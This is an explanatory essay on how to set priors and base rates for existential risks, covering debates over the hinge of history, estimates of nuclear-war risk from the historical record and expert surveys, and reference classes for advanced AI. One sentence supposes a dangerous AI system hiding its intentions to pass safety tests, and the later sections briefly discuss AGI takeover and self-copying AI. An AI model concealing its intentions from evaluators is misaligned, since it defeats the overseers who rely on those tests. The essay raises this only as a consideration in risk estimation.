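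The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter-Chappell have argued about how small a default probability can reasonably be. Yetter-Chappell's *Rule high stakes in, not out* argues that a 99% chance that little is at stake hardly lowers the expected stakes. If the future at risk could contain 10³⁰ people, a 1% chance of that future still amounts to 10²⁸ people in expectation.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects that this reasoning needs a probability like 1% to begin with and offers no new evidence for it. His main target is the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that humanity is passing through a short period of great danger. The versions that make preventing extinction look most valuable combine four claims:

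- existential risk is very high now, for example 10 to 20% this century;
- it will fall sharply within a few centuries;
- the fall will be by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000;
- the risk will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years.

Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give the combination a probability of 1%, or even one in a million billion. Anybody can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as his example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would happily give that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless such scenarios can be invented, and most exclude one another, but at most a hundred mutually exclusive futures can have a probability of 1% each. He concludes that a detailed claim about the distant future should start with a tiny probability and keep it until someone gives an argument for a higher one.

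In the comments on Thorstad's essay, Yetter-Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for a particular probability. He had been criticising an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", as if that were enough to dismiss the hypothesis. He argued that a hypothesis with inconclusive support, or even one that is probably false, can still deserve enough credence to matter. He thought a time of perils was far more credible than the carols, and he rejected the idea that one side's priors are justified by default while the other side has to argue for its own.

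Yetter-Chappell is right about the multiplication, but it works equally well for the carols, so his argument depends entirely on his judgement that they are less credible. Thorstad is right to ask for a defence of the 1%, but his point about mutually exclusive futures is strongest against the full combination of four claims. The claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 involves no prediction about the next billion years, and listing more ways to survive doesn't make extinction less likely. Thorstad also considers a significant near-term risk from AI or engineered disease implausible, but he needs arguments about AI and disease to show that.

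### Is it improbable to live at a decisive time?

In a 2020 paper, MacAskill tries to calculate how probable it should seem that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, before looking at any evidence about nuclear weapons or AI. He calls a person influential if she can do a great deal of expected good with a given amount of money or time. People alive today are among the most influential ever if extinction is a serious danger now, they can reduce that danger, and a vast future lies ahead if humanity survives.

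He answers with the self-sampling assumption, which says that a person should reason as if she were a random member of the whole population. For example, someone in Scotland has a prior chance of 100 in 5.4 million of being among the 100 funniest people there. If 100 trillion people are still to come, her chance of being among the million most influential people ever is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people might follow, and her chance would fall to one in a million trillion.

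Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill doubts that the arguments about AI and other dangers are anywhere near that strong, because they are informal and few outside critics had examined them closely by 2020.

A low prior doesn't always make something hard to believe. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet a person who sees the cards dealt can easily believe the order she sees. But if they come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, she should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill is similarly suspicious of the conclusion that we live at the most important time in history. He thinks people are more likely to reach it through faulty reasoning than because it is true, especially as current events always seem important and people who want action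 on extinction, himself included, have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

This argument doesn't limit the probability of extinction. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that the claim MacAskill considers improbable includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will live in the future. Someone who thinks humanity will probably die out this century can agree that the claim is improbable, because she doesn't expect those people to exist.

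Mogensen therefore drops the assumption and allows for uncertainty about how many people will follow. The right prior is then the average of 1/N, where N is the size of the population, and this can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose a party is equally likely to have 10 guests or 1,000. A guest's chance of being the host's favourite is half of 1/10 plus half of 1/1,000, or about 5%. Dividing 1 by the average number of guests, 505, gives only 0.2%. Almost all of the 5% comes from the small party, where each guest has a much better chance.

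Similarly, a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last greatly raises the prior. If it is the last, a person's chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is 1 in 7,700. Multiplying by the 10% chance gives 1 in 77,000, which is at least 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

But the 10% is itself an estimate of extinction risk, which is the number in dispute. Someone who thought this generation had a one-in-a-million chance of being the last would get about one in 8 billion. Because the prior for influence depends so heavily on the prior for extinction, we can't use it to decide which extinction estimate is right.

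### Ord's case for early times

In comments on an earlier version of MacAskill's paper, Ord criticised a different assumption, that the probability should be spread evenly over everyone who will ever live. Ord thinks it should favour early times, because some events can happen only once. If a decisive event has a 1% chance of happening in each century until it occurs, the chance that it comes in the first century is 1%. The chance that it comes in the hundredth is 0.37%, because it must first fail to happen in the previous 99. For the thousandth century, the chance is less than one in two million.

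Nobody knows the true chance per century, so Ord proposes starting with a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics that spreads belief over all possible rates and gives extra weight to those near zero and near one. If the event hasn't happened in n centuries, its probability in the next is

½ ÷ (n + 1)

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the estimated chance of extinction in the next century is about 1 in 4,000. Laplace's rule, which gives every possible extinction rate equal weight, would roughly double that estimate. Neither estimate depends on how many trillions of people might live later.

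Ord also suggested counting people instead of centuries, since more can happen in a century with billions of people than in one with a few thousand. He estimated that about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, which raises the prior from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 40. This hundredfold increase comes from the change of unit, not from any new evidence about the dangers.

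MacAskill objects to this sensitivity in a footnote. He also objects that the method treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives, such as "funniest", and that it would have predicted that the most influential people were very likely in the past. The last objection is fair. Before the first human was born, the Jeffreys prior would have given the decisive event a 98.7% chance of happening within 2,000 centuries. This does little harm to estimates of extinction, because everyone can see that it hasn't happened and update, but it is a problem for influence, because nobody can check whether the most influential century has already passed. The decisive event might, for example, have been the founding of a world religion.

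Influence is also hard to define. *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (Roussos, Adler and colleagues, 2025) examined six existing definitions of a hinge of history and one of its own, and found that none of the seven met all three of its criteria. Ord's formula therefore seems more useful for extinction, a clear event that can happen only once, than for the question he and MacAskill were debating.

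MacAskill concedes that the prior should change a great deal because the world economy cannot keep growing at its present rate. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, then there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around the present. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives this century a prior of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. This is far from proof that we face a crisis, but a prior of that size can be moved by ordinary evidence.

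Suppose that people with these different starting points all receive the same evidence, with a "decisive" likelihood ratio of 100:

| Starting point | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, with 100 trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% |
| Mogensen, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 0.13% |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 4,000 | 2.4% |
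| Ord, counting people | 1 in 40 | 72% |

The comparison is loose, because the first two rows are about being among the million most influential people and the last two are about the timing of a decisive event. But the choice between Ord's two ways of counting is enough to make one person think the event unlikely and another expect it.

### What can justify a prior

We can't choose between the priors in the table by checking them for consistency, but frequencies help where they exist. Anyone who put the risk from asteroids at 5% a century would have to explain how humans have survived for 200,000 years, and neither side of the AI debate defends such an estimate. For AI, people have to argue about which frequencies are relevant.

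Ways of setting priors can also be tested by how well they have worked on other questions. MacAskill has tried this informally since 2017. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned from mechanisms had done better than those who relied on broad historical patterns, citing Covid and its vaccines, solar power, and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had improved greatly, and by 2025 he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. MacAskill, who had argued for a tiny prior, thus came to favour reasoning from mechanisms. But he admits that he kept no formal score, and much of his evidence comes from people in his own community, whose successes he was likely to notice. The successes were also forecasts of trends, and someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

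A prior must also exclude the evidence that will be used to update it. Someone who starts from the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey and then raises it because of recent progress in AI may be counting that progress twice, since the researchers who answered had already seen much of it.

If two people agree on the likelihood ratios and receive enough evidence, their priors eventually stop mattering. With a combined likelihood ratio of 100,000, the person who started at 1 in 1,000 reaches 99% and the one who started at 1 in 5 reaches 99.996%. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who share a prior must agree if each one's credence is common knowledge between them, even if they have seen different evidence. People with different priors can go on disagreeing without either being irrational.

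Survival is too weak as evidence to settle the disagreement soon. If one person puts the risk at 10% a decade and another at 0.1%, a decade without a catastrophe favours the second view by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999/0.9). It would take about 500 years without a catastrophe to reach a factor of 208, the gap between the sceptics and the worried forecasters.

Faster agreement would have to come from evidence short of catastrophe, and people often disagree about how much such evidence should change their estimates. If an AI system passes every safety test, someone who trusts the tests may think that result is ten times more likely if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. Someone who thinks a dangerous system would hide its intentions expects it to pass either way, so her likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her estimate barely changes.

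## What does a record without nuclear war say about the risk of one?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This record is more informative than any evidence available on extinction, because the weapons exist, we know when the danger began, and historians have found dozens of occasions when a nuclear war might have started. But the record is short, and published estimates of the annual risk still range from about 0.05% to 3%.

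### What 81 quiet years can show

Suppose the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war is the same every year. Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out what a person should believe about such a chance if she knows nothing except the record. He started from a uniform prior, which treats every annual chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A game with random numbers gives his answer without any calculus:

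1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and let it be the annual chance of nuclear use.
2. Draw another number for each year. If it is lower than the first number, nuclear use happens that year.
3. For 81 years to pass quietly, the first number must be the lowest of 82. The chance of that is 1 in 82.
4. For 155 years to pass quietly, which takes the world to 2100, it must be the lowest of 156. The chance of that is 1 in 156.
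5. If the first 81 years were quiet, the chance that the next 74 are quiet too is therefore (1/156) ÷ (1/82), or 53%.

That leaves a 47% chance of nuclear use by 2100. In general, after n quiet years, the chance of at least one event in the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Statisticians call this Laplace's rule of succession. For next year alone it gives 1 in 83, or about 1.2%.

The uniform prior is odd because anyone who adopts it starts out 99% sure that the annual risk is above 1%. The Jeffreys prior, which Ord used for extinction, weights each possible annual risk p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so risks below 1% get about 6% of the weight instead of 1%. Statisticians like the Jeffreys prior because, unlike the uniform prior, it gives the same answer whether they work in probabilities or in odds. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of nuclear use by 2100 is very close to 1 − √(81/155), or 28%.

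Both answers also depend on how the analyst describes the record:

| Record | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 81 quiet years since Nagasaki | 47% | 28% |
| The same record in days | 48% | 28% |
| The same record in decades | 45% | 27% |
| From 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals | 51% | 30% |
| From 1991, after the Cold War | 67% | 43% |
| From January 1945, with that year counted as a year of nuclear use | 72% | 62% |

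The unit of time hardly matters, because switching from years to days multiplies the number of past and future periods by the same factor. Ord's switch from centuries to people mattered far more, because so many of the people who have ever lived are alive now. The start date also matters more than the unit of time. Someone who thinks the Cold War is irrelevant to today's risks has to exclude more than half of the years without nuclear war, which raises her estimate. Counting Hiroshima as a nuclear war raises it even more, although Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

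Neither prior allows for a specific reason to think the risk is tiny. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that deterrence works almost perfectly, with an annual risk of 0.01%, and uses the uniform prior for the other 50%. The quiet years were nearly certain if deterrence works that well, but had only a 1 in 82 chance under the uniform prior. She should therefore be 99% sure that deterrence works that well, and her estimate of the risk by 2100 falls from 47% to 1.3%. Even if she had started with a 10% chance that deterrence works that well, her estimate would fall to about 5%.

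The years without nuclear war can rule out a high annual risk. At 10% a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been about 1 in 5,000. At 1% it would have been 44%, and at 0.1%, 92%. The record therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only about two, and barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%.

### Counting the times it nearly happened

Nobody had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner Concorde until July 2000, when one hit debris on the runway. A tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that a proper analysis might have grounded the fleet beforehand. Counting crashes would not have revealed the danger, but Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced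 a fuel tank.

Hellman wants to study nuclear war in the same way. He puts the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1% a year, meaning between a third of a per cent and 3%. At those rates, a child born today would have a 25% to 92% chance of seeing one within 85 years.

Hellman reaches his estimate by ruling out higher and lower ones. A risk of 10% a year is too high, because the world went 66 years without nuclear war between 1955 and the time of his analysis. He argues that 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that the world could go on as it is for about a thousand years before war became likely. The Cuban Missile Crisis was the only crisis of its severity in those 66 years, so a thousand years should bring about fifteen. He thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

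The answer depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and Kennedy and his advisers disagreed about that. Kennedy's estimate of between one in three and one in two was at the high end. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real risk, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, remembered thinking he might not survive the week.

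With Kennedy's lower figure, the chance that at least one of fifteen such crises leads to war is 99.8%. With Bundy's figure, the chance is 14%, and Hellman's argument against an annual risk of 0.1% fails. One such crisis every 66 years would contribute an annual risk of about 0.015% on Bundy's odds and 0.5 to 0.8% on Kennedy's.

Hellman has good reasons for distrusting Bundy's figure. The Americans did not know that the Soviets had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion, or that the submarines they were harassing carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one crew member, a submarine captain gave the order to arm his torpedo before another officer talked him down. Hellman suggests a roughly 25% chance that the captain would have used it. But Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that in other accounts the submarine was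 never close to firing. The 25% therefore depends on a judgement about which witness to believe.

Hellman's earlier work gave lower figures. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite his 2008 estimate of a 0.02 to 0.5% chance per year of a war between the US and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman called this a lower bound because it covered only one way deterrence could fail. He had also chosen cautious inputs to avoid sounding alarmist, a practice he has since dropped.

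By October 2022, Hellman thought the war in Ukraine had raised the risk of nuclear war. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years and the new risk to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, that is a rise from about 1.1% a year to 17%. Earlier that year, forecasters in the *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* project had put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%, almost fifty times lower than Hellman's new figure. Both estimates made it likely that any single year would pass without nuclear war, so the absence of one in the period that followed did little to show which was right.

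### A tree of false alarms

A nuclear war could also be inadvertent, meaning that a government wrongly concludes it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) studied this risk for the US and Russia using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back through its possible causes. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, and adds the rates of routes that could each lead to the disaster on their own.

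In the American system, a warning normally has to pass several checks. A satellite or radar picks up something that looks like a missile, and operators investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they call a conference to assess the threat. If confidence is still high, they brief the president, who must decide before incoming missiles could cripple the response. He might have half an hour if the missiles come from another continent, and practically no time if they come from a submarine near the coast.

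Barrett and colleagues based the rate of false alarms on public American figures, which were available only for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that Russia's warning system works in much the same way and that in a crisis both countries would act on one type of sensor instead of two. Another branch of the tree covers terrorist attacks that a government might mistake for an attack by the other country.

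The least certain input is what a leader would do if a convincing false alarm came when relations were good. The main version of the model, "Danger Calm", includes some chance of a launch in that situation, while in a "Safe Calm" version a launch outside a crisis is essentially impossible.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one serious false alarm reaches a leader each year, that crises take up 1% of the time, and that a leader would launch in response to one alarm in 100 during a crisis. Crises then contribute a risk of 0.01% a year (0.01 × 0.01). If the leader would also launch in response to one alarm in 1,000 in calm times, calm times contribute nearly 0.1% a year, because they are so much more common. Assuming "Safe Calm" instead of "Danger Calm" would cut the total by a factor of eleven. Nobody has data on the chance of a launch in calm times,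 since no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm.

False alarms can be taken as evidence that the risk of nuclear war is high or that it is low. In 1960, American early-warning systems reported a Russian missile attack with "99.9% certainty" after detecting the rising moon, according to Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* The incident shows that warning systems can be almost certain and wrong, but also that officers can catch the error.

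### Why a longer list of incidents doesn't settle it

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war. Their model has 14 scenarios, including deliberate attack, escalation from a conventional war, and a terrorist bomb that sets off a war between states. They also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars. They declined to calculate a probability because doing so would take "considerable guesswork" and the result would probably be quite mistaken. They would have needed to know how close each incident came to nuclear war, and the studies they cite disagree about this. One found that many incidents came quite close, while another found that none since the Second World War did.

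Counting incidents instead of years barely changes the estimate. Laplace's rule, applied to 60 incidents without a nuclear war, gives a chance of 1 in 62 that the next one leads to war. At the list's rate of about 0.8 incidents a year, that is 1.3% a year, almost the same as the 1.2% from counting years without war. An incident-based estimate can improve on the simple rule only if it includes judgements about how close the incidents came to war.

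The statistician Spencer Graves thinks analysts should make those judgements anyway. His method is to list incidents, model the time between them, and estimate the chance that a repetition of each one would lead to war. When someone dismissed this as rank speculation, he replied that refusing to speculate in practice means treating the probability as negligible. That's a fair point about governments, which have to set policy with or without an estimate. But it doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and his prototype used only two incidents.

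The list of known close calls is also incomplete. Bennett notes that it is biased because some records are classified, and that the true number is presumably higher than the public one. More hidden incidents would mean more chances for war to start, but also more occasions on which safeguards worked.

### Can survivors learn from having survived?

The survivorship problem that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered for natural hazards also applies to nuclear war. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes it as an "anthropic shadow" over the historical data. On this argument, 81 years without extinction are no evidence of safety, because survivors would look back on a past without extinction whether the annual risk had been 0.01% or 10%.

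Critics often answer with a story from the philosopher John Leslie, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and they all miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

To put the same reply in numbers, imagine 1,000 planets where nuclear weapons are safe and everyone survives, and another 1,000 where they are so dangerous that only 100 survive. Of the 1,100 surviving planets, 1,000 are safe. Inhabitants who can't tell which kind of planet they live on should therefore think theirs is probably safe, just as they would if survivorship were no problem. A defender of the anthropic shadow can object that there is only one Earth and that its inhabitants could never have found themselves on a dead one. The two sides disagree about whether a person may treat her own existence as something that could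 have turned out otherwise, and philosophers haven't settled the question.

Survivorship bias matters less for nuclear war than for extinction. A war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive to remember it, so the absence of such wars is ordinary evidence about the risk. Even for a war that killed half of humanity, the correction for survivorship is less than a factor of two. Suppose the danger had been so great that only one possible history in ten avoided such a war. Across all ten histories, 18% of the people alive afterwards would see a record without war, though only 10% of the histories avoided one.

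The anthropic shadow also can't explain the absence of smaller disasters, since those would have left survivors to record them. If extinction had been a serious possibility every year since 1945, we would expect the record to include some limited nuclear wars, and it includes none. We would also expect many narrow escapes, so the argument again depends on how narrow the known ones were.

### What experts and forecasters expect

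For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%.

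The worried participants pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control treaties. The others cited deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the long record of non-use. Some also doubted that a nuclear war would kill 10 million people without an extensive exchange of strikes on major cities.

The typical participant thought the use of nuclear weapons in war less likely than Laplace's rule implies. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a deliberate detonation, other than a test, before 2030, and a 1.3% chance of one launched in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way. The superforecasters' medians were lower, at 0.5% and 0.1%. For use in war over the same period, the uniform prior gives about 7% and the Jeffreys prior about 3%. Most participants evidently expected deterrence to work fairly well before they looked at the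 record, but at least a quarter of the experts gave each kind of detonation a chance of 10% or more.

Participants disagreed about how an accidental nuclear explosion, the most serious kind of near miss, would change the risk of a catastrophe. About half of the experts would raise their forecast after such an explosion, but roughly 15% of participants would lower theirs, because they thought the shock would make governments act. Something similar happened after the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline. An incident can therefore be evidence that the risk was high at the time and also a reason why it is lower now.

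Converting the main estimates to annual rates makes them easier to compare, though the events differ:

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, uniform prior | any use in war | 1.2% |
| The same record, Jeffreys prior | any use in war | 0.6% |
| 79 security experts in 2005, cited by Williams and colleagues | nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Hellman | major nuclear war | 0.3–3% |
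| Metaculus forecasters in 2025, cited by Shulman and Thornley | war with dozens of detonations | 0.26% |
| Experts in the 2024 survey | over 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters in the 2024 survey | over 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | death of over 10% of humanity | 0.05% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The tournament's threshold for deaths was about eighty times the 2024 survey's, yet the annual rates are the same. This may be partly because the two groups answered at different times and were not identical. They may also have believed that any war bad enough to kill 10 million people would go on to kill hundreds of millions. But perhaps the word "nuclear" influenced their answers more than the number of deaths did.

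### From the first bomb to an all-out war

A single nuclear detonation is very different from a war between superpowers, and estimates of how likely one is to lead to the other vary widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops held in 2024 on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six experts and skilled forecasters worked through hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with twenty-five deaths. For each crisis, they estimated the chance of escalation from one step to the next: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear strike on a US state. They could also estimate the chance of skipping steps.

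In one of the Chinese crises, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war were twenty orders of magnitude apart. If the crisis happened once a second, the highest estimate would imply an all-out nuclear war after eleven seconds, and the lowest would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Small differences in the estimates for each step explain part of this. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance yields a risk of 1 in 100,000, while giving each 1% yields 1 in 10 billion. Participants also imagined escalation differently. In one North Korean crisis, one person was almost certain that any attack on a US state would follow directly from the opening incident, while another was certain that it would come one step at a time. Most participants stressed in discussion how uncertain escalation is, but they usually assigned 70 to 75%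 of the risk to just one of sixteen paths.

Participants agreed more about what happens after the first use. In about two-thirds of cases, they thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop at the adversary's first use and least likely to stop at an attack on a US state. The 2024 survey also suggests that most nuclear use would stay well short of catastrophe. The median expert would multiply the risk of 10 million deaths by four if a deliberate detonation took place before 2030. Applying that to the median forecast of 5% gives only about 20%.

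### Nuclear winter and the last steps

Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, as Shulman and Thornley report, and the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. The two figures are consistent if about one full-scale war in fifty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 4% and the chance of extinction at 0.074%, which implies that about one such catastrophe in 54 would end the species. The similar ratios help explain why their headline figure for nuclear war is so close to Ord's.

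The harm from a full-scale nuclear war would depend largely on the weather afterwards. Some studies predict a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years, and temperature and rainfall drop far enough to kill most crops. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected deaths from famine after a nuclear war between the US and Russia. Other researchers doubt that the atmospheric effects would be so severe. The dispute is mainly about how much soot the fires would produce and how much would rise too high for rain to wash it out. Shulman thinks a severe winter is less likely than the famine estimate implies. He also expects fewer warheads and has more faith in emergency food supplies, but he still expects billions of deaths.

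Without a nuclear winter, a war that killed everyone in the US and Russia, nearly 500 million people, would still kill less than a tenth of humanity. To count as a global catastrophe, it would also have to devastate much of Europe or Asia. With a severe winter, the death toll would be several times the one-tenth threshold, and most of the deaths would be in countries that no missile had hit.

Extinction is much harder to reach in either case. A famine that killed 5.5 billion people would leave more than two billion alive, and it would become an existential catastrophe only if the survivors died out too or permanently lost the ability to rebuild. Suppose a full-scale war has a 50% chance of causing a severe winter, and such a winter has a 4% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives Ord's one in fifty. Someone who agrees with him about everything else, including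 the chance of war, but puts the chance of a severe winter at 5% should lower the estimate of existential risk from nuclear war from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

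## Which past events are a fair comparison for advanced AI?

Analysts of nuclear war have 81 years of history to draw on, though they disagree about when to start counting. Advanced AI, meaning AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything, has no history, so any base rate for it has to come from other events. People have tried past inventions, extinct mammals and recalled cars, which give rates from zero to 67%.

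### One event, many classes

The young driver who applied for car insurance belonged to one class with a claim rate of 8% and another with a rate of 3%. An insurer with enough records can instead use the rate for young owners of her model of car. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If two classes conflict and nobody has figures for their overlap, he thought the only remedy was to collect them.

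That remedy isn't available for AI. Someone may reasonably regard advanced AI as both a new technology and something like a new intelligent species, but the only thing in both classes is advanced AI itself, which hasn't arrived yet.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects versions of all the main accounts of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, although many philosophers consider it a difficulty only for people who define probability as frequency. He splits the problem into two questions. The first is what the driver's probability of a claim really is, and he thinks it disappears once we accept that every probability is relative to some condition. Her probability is 8% given her age and town, and 3% given her car, and the two don't contradict each other.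 The second question is which of these figures to act on, and it remains because the insurer still has to charge her a single premium.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote an example from Tetlock. In 2015 many people expected Greece to leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Tetlock points out that "Grexit" could count as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. The first class has thousands of members, most of them nothing like Greece, while the last has far fewer members but much closer matches. Tetlock thinks forecasters can learn from such classes even when an event looks unique. Greece kept the euro, but one outcome isn't enough to tell which class gave the best estimate.

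### Counting catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, began *Base Rates for Catastrophe* (2023) with events that had killed a large share of humanity. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in under a decade: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars.

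Eleven of the seventeen happened after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year. He found that among events of this size, those ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common. This puts the rate of events that kill 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

That 5% is an extrapolation, because the deadliest event since 1500 on his list, the Second World War, killed 3.1% of humanity. Only the Black Death (27%) and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian (15%) killed more than a tenth. Two such events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, half of his, though patchy ancient records may have missed some. The world has also been unusually calm since about 1960. If the true rate for the 1% events were still 2% a year, there would be about a 20% chance of no such event in the 80 years after 1945, so the calm may be partly luck.

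Extending the same rule to extinction would give an annual extinction rate of 1 in 5,000, well above the strict limit of 1 in 14,000 that follows from humanity's long survival. The rule must therefore fail somewhere between events that kill a tenth of humanity and events that kill everyone.

Steinhardt then asked what AI has in common with the things that have killed people on this scale. Novelty isn't enough, because none of the many technologies people have invented has caused a catastrophe of this size. The causes on his list either started out large, like a change in climate, or had some way of spreading, as plagues do by copying themselves and armies do by coordinating thousands of people. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, and developers could perhaps train them to coordinate in groups far larger than the roughly 150 people humans evolved to deal with. He also acknowledged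 that AI might prevent some catastrophes, for example by helping with famine or climate change.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% for everything else over the next 25 years. The paper describes the 10% as a personal expectation to be justified separately, and it doesn't follow from the historical counts. Someone who thinks that copying software has little in common with the spread of a plague could accept every number in the paper's table and add almost nothing for AI.

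### Inventions, faulty cars and mammoths

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, dated 22 May 2023, is the broadest attempt to find base rates for AI. It won a second prize of $37,500 in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Freitas-Groff was interested in superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). For each class of past events, he tried to find how often something like extinction followed and what share of the available resources the newcomer ended up with.

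**Earlier inventions** are the most obvious class, since AI is an invention. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior. Freitas-Groff used the same Jeffreys formula as Ord, ½ ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of harmless cases. He counted threatening inventions both by broad category and one by one, and got estimates between 0.6% and 6.3%. The formula gives 6.25% for seven harmless categories and 0.61% for 81 harmless inventions, so the result depends heavily on how inventions are counted.

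Seven cases are also too few to rule out a high risk. If each category of threatening invention had a 48% chance of ending humanity, seven harmless ones in a row would still happen about once in a hundred tries. The strongest objection to the class is that people worry about AI because it may be able to pursue goals of its own, while a steam engine has no goals and can't devise plans when unsupervised.

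**Industrial transformations** resemble what many people expect of AI because they changed how nearly everyone lived and worked, so they are useful for estimating the chance of upheaval. Freitas-Groff estimates that a major invention has about a 14% chance of transforming society, with a range from 1% to 18% depending on what counts as major and as transformative. They are less useful for estimating the chance of extinction. There are two cases, the farming and industrial revolutions, and neither caused human extinction. The Jeffreys formula then gives a 17% chance of extinction from the next such transformation, but this figure mainly reflects how little we can learn from two cases.

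Steinhardt wondered whether analysts should count catastrophes per doubling of the world economy instead of per year. The economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries, so if catastrophes tracked doublings, there should now be many more per decade. He didn't see that in his data. The main difference between past growth and advanced AI is that industrial machines replaced muscle while people went on running the factories, whereas advanced AI might run them too.

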